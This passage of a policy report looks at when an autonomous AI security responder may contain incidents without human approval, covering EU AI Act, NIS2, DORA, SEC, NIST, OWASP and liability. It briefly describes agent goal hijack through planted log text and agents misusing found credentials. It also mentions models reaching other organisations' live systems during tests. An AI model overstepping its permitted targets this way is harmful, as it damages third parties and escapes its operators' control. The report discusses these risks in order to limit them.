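| A release or other undo step fails | Require approval until staff have fixed and retested it |

The third condition needs a numerical threshold. If the company accepted an error rate of 0.1%, one wrong isolation in 200 isn't alarming, since a responder with that error rate would make at least one about 18% of the time. It would make two or more less than 2% of the time, so two are a good reason to stop. The company can count wrong isolations only if someone keeps checking them after human approval is removed. A fall in employee complaints isn't enough, because some employees may not know whom to tell.

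If an action goes back to requiring human approval at night, nothing may happen until morning. An attacker who knows what restores the approval requirement could also trigger it deliberately, for example by planting text that is easy to recognise as tampering, and then attack while the responder waits for an analyst. Ordinary playbooks should therefore still handle the clearest alerts, and the company should notify the analyst on duty as soon as an action requires approval again.

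When the vendor says it has fixed a fault, someone at the company who is responsible for the affected systems should decide whether to restore the responder's autonomy, based on cases from the corrected version. If the responder misread a support tool, for example, the new cases should include that tool, and the count of clean isolations restarts from zero.

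## Legal duties, standards and responsibility for a wrong action

A company that lets a responder act without approval is still legally responsible for the consequences. Most of the binding rules are older than AI responders and don't mention agents. They cover the company's services, its reports to regulators and its access to other people's computers. Documents specifically about agents are mostly guidance, so ignoring them doesn't in itself break the law. The EU's AI Act is a binding law about AI, but its strictest duties probably don't apply to most responders.

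### Is a responder high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale.

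Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list security response. The closest entry covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows that entry so that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

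A responder that isolates office laptops and disables employees' accounts is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk under this entry. The classification is less clear for a responder at a water company that can also isolate the server controlling the pumps.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, classifies cybersecurity monitoring for an electricity grid as not high-risk. But the system in that example only alerts security staff, and it runs separately from the operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. A responder that can disconnect a pump's controller does more than alert staff, and it does not run separately from the OT.

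The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. The definition depends on more than a system's purpose, and includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this can include systems that initially seem unrelated to safety. A responder that wrongly isolates a pump controller could plausibly endanger people or property in this way. The cybersecurity exclusion may not protect such a responder, because it appears in a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

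According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines also limit the infrastructure entry to systems used by companies that the government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive. The same responder could be high-risk at a designated water company but not at a smaller one without the designation. A designated company doesn't have to tell the vendor about its status, but it can require high-risk compliance when it buys the product.

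According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider hasn't expressly and consistently excluded them. If the vendor of a general-purpose responder wants to avoid the duties for high-risk systems, it should therefore exclude the control of physical infrastructure in its contract, manual and advertising. The company using the responder can enforce this exclusion by keeping OT systems off the responder's list of permitted targets.

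Which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act is not settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some of their examples are also hard to reconcile. They classify a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions as high-risk, but not one that detects anomalies for an operator to check.

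Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour at work, which could include a responder that scores staff as possible insider threats. Its entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so holding a suspicious payment shouldn't bring a responder under that entry.

### What human oversight would require

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight a high-risk responder needs. The provider must design the responder so that the people overseeing it can monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its actions, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the responder's risks, autonomy and context of use.

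Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for some remote biometric identification systems. A high-risk responder could therefore isolate a machine at the "acts and reports" level if staff could oversee it effectively. A related recital, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls where appropriate for built-in limits that the system can't override. A policy check and a cap outside the responder's control would fit that description.

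The stop procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping a responder doesn't release the machines it has isolated, so a safe state would probably have to include a tested way to reconnect them without the responder.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

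According to McCann FitzGerald, an Annex III system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors may change a responder's model every few months, and one of these changes could end the exemption. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the model alone counts as a significant design change.

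Two lighter duties already apply to responders that aren't high-risk. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, although they needn't guarantee any particular level. The Act's transparency rules, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. If the responder messages the finance employee at 02:10 to ask whether the login is genuine, it probably has to say that it is an AI.

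### Reporting an outage the responder caused

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, an outage can be a reportable incident even if there was no attack. The directive defines an incident by its effect on data and services, including their availability. If an AI responder takes a hospital's booking system offline by mistake, the hospital may have to report the outage as it would report ransomware.

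National laws set most of the detailed security requirements under NIS2. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, explains in its *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) that the EU sets the requirements directly for several kinds of digital service because these services cross borders. Under the EU rules, a cloud provider must report any incident that makes a service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

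Banks and other financial companies have been subject to DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, since January 2025. Suppose a responder wrongly isolates the servers that process a bank's payments, stopping payments for three hours and costing €150,000. The incident would count as "major" because it passes two of DORA's thresholds, two hours of downtime for a critical function and €100,000 in losses. DORA covers only unplanned events, so the bank could argue that the outage is exempt because it had authorised the responder to isolate servers. That argument seems weak, because nobody planned to stop payments.

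In the United States, a 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. It defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the company's systems or information. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accident can qualify even without malicious activity. It is less certain whether the rule covers an incident caused by a responder that acted within its authority but was wrong about the attack.

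| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notification |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one |
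| SEC disclosure rule | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | An amendment once missing information is available |

The first NIS2 report, due within a day, must state whether the company suspects a malicious act. After a false containment, staff therefore have that long to work out whether there was ever an attacker. They shouldn't just repeat the responder's diagnosis, so they need records that show which evidence led to the action.

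NIS2 and DORA require companies to have procedures for handling incidents, but neither specifies when a machine may act alone. Their requirements are less specific than those of Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have automatic checks. NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. Directors should therefore know which actions the responder takes without approval.

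### Guidance on incidents and agents

The main US guidance on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US standards institute. Revision 3, from April 2025, links incident response to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's examples of containment include security software that acts automatically and staff who choose the actions themselves. It therefore allows automatic containment, but it wasn't written for an agent that chooses among several responses. Private companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or regulator requires it.

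NIST has begun preparing guidance specifically for AI agents. In 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In early 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure agents, and published a concept paper on identifying them and authorising what they do. The concept paper is relevant to responders that share a login with other programs. These preparatory documents created no legal duties.

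The most direct official advice is the joint guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies wrote it for agents in general rather than for incident response. Besides its advice on high-impact actions, it recommends the following:

- The system should hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.
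- The agent should have no write access to logs.
- The company's policies should state who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns the risk.
- The company should have a tested plan for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

The last item is easy to overlook in a SOC, where the compromised agent might be the one that normally does the containing.

The agencies give an example of why accountability has to be clear in advance. Several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. Nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused it, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. In another example, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad permissions to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. A company in that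 position would struggle to prove that its vendor was at fault.

The guidance isn't law, and the agencies say it isn't legal advice. It could still matter in a dispute, because NIS2 requires security measures to take account of the state of the art, and a regulator or court might ask why a company ignored advice from six national agencies.

The agencies also refer readers to a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers. The list is voluntary and was written for agents. Several of its entries describe problems a responder can have:

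| OWASP risk | Example for a responder |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text in a log leads it to weaken a security setting |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | It uses a permitted isolation command on the wrong server |
| Identity and privilege abuse | It logs in with a password it found on a copied disk |
| Cascading failures | One wrong diagnosis isolates 5,000 laptops |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An analyst approves a harmful repair because the explanation is convincing |

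A list like this helps a company check that it hasn't forgotten a type of failure. It doesn't cover how often each type happens or how much evidence a company needs before it stops requiring human approval.

### Industrial control systems

In a factory or power station, disconnecting a computer can be more dangerous than leaving an intruder on it for a few more minutes, because operators may be unable to monitor a physical process that keeps running. NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) security, Special Publication 800-82 Revision 3 (2023), notes that even a reboot may be unacceptable in such a system. Security controls also shouldn't hinder an operator who has to act in an emergency.

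The international standard IEC 62443 is stricter. Its part 3-3, on control system security, prohibits security measures that harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports them. Accounts needed for those functions must not be locked out, even temporarily. A responder that disables suspicious accounts everywhere would violate this requirement if it disabled a control-room operator's account.

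Neither document was written with AI agents in mind. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, and equipment buyers often write IEC 62443 into their contracts. CISA and its partners have also published principles for using AI in OT, which call for human oversight and a way to fail safely.

A responder at a water company could sensibly contain office machines by itself but only recommend actions on the control network. It could also block the connection between the two networks if engineers have confirmed that the plant runs safely without that connection.

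### Acting outside the company's network

Suppose the responder traces the 02:10 thief to a rented server that holds copies of the company's customer records, and finds the server's password in one of the thief's scripts. The responder could log in and delete the copies, but the company would risk breaking the law if it did.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging one. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has similar offences. Neither has a general exception for victims who want their data back. Bills in the US Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed companies to take some action on an attacker's computer, but they didn't become law.

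The server may also belong to another victim. Attackers often work through machines they have broken into, so the responder might delete files at a hospital that knows nothing about the theft. If the server is in another country, that country's law may also apply.

Both laws depend on what a person intended or knew, so they are hard to apply when an agent acts unprompted, as Claude and OpenAI models did when they reached other organisations' live systems during tests. A prosecutor would probably look at the people who set up the agent. Staff who told the responder to recover stolen data "by any means" would be in a worse position than staff whose responder ignored a clear ban. The company could face a civil claim in either case.

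The policy check should therefore reject any change to a system or account that isn't on the company's own list. The responder can still block traffic to the thief's server from inside the company's network and prepare a report for the hosting provider and the police. Its access to cloud accounts and supplier portals needs limits too, since permission to read a supplier's order system doesn't allow it to disable users' accounts there.

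### Who pays for a wrong action

A wrong containment usually involves three companies: the one that deployed the responder, the vendor that sold it and the developer of the underlying model. Customers and regulators will normally turn to the company that deployed it. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance when it relies on a technology supplier.

The company can't easily shift the blame to the software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved only a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a responder.

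How much the company can recover from the vendor depends mainly on their contract. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a responder that causes a $5 million outage, such a cap would leave it with at least $4.8 million of the loss.

A lawsuit over ordinary security software is testing how far a contract can limit a vendor's liability. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at around $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to a far smaller amount. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they were true. In the trespass claim, Delta says CrowdStrike changed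 Delta's computers in a way the airline hadn't authorised. A vendor whose autonomous responder goes beyond the customer's settings could face a similar claim.

The model developer usually has a contract with the vendor rather than with the company that suffers the outage. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information about their models to companies that build on them, but this doesn't make the developers pay for a vendor's mistakes. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company can't use it to recover the cost of an outage.

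In *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Atir recommended that the US Congress define legal liability for agents. The government would first set up a national register of agents in critical sectors and a system for classifying their risks.

Insurance may not cover the losses from a wrong action. Cyber policies often distinguish a security failure, such as a break-in, from a system failure, such as a faulty update. A false containment looks more like a system failure, for which cover may be optional, have a lower limit or start only after several hours. Some policies also cover a deliberate shutdown to stop an attack, but an insurer might dispute a claim if there was no attack or no person made the decision. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from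 January 2026.

A company should settle its insurance coverage and vendor contract before it removes human approval. It can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an outage that its own responder causes when there was no attack. It can ask the vendor for a higher liability cap for actions outside the agreed list, notice before the model changes, and access to the responder's records after an incident.
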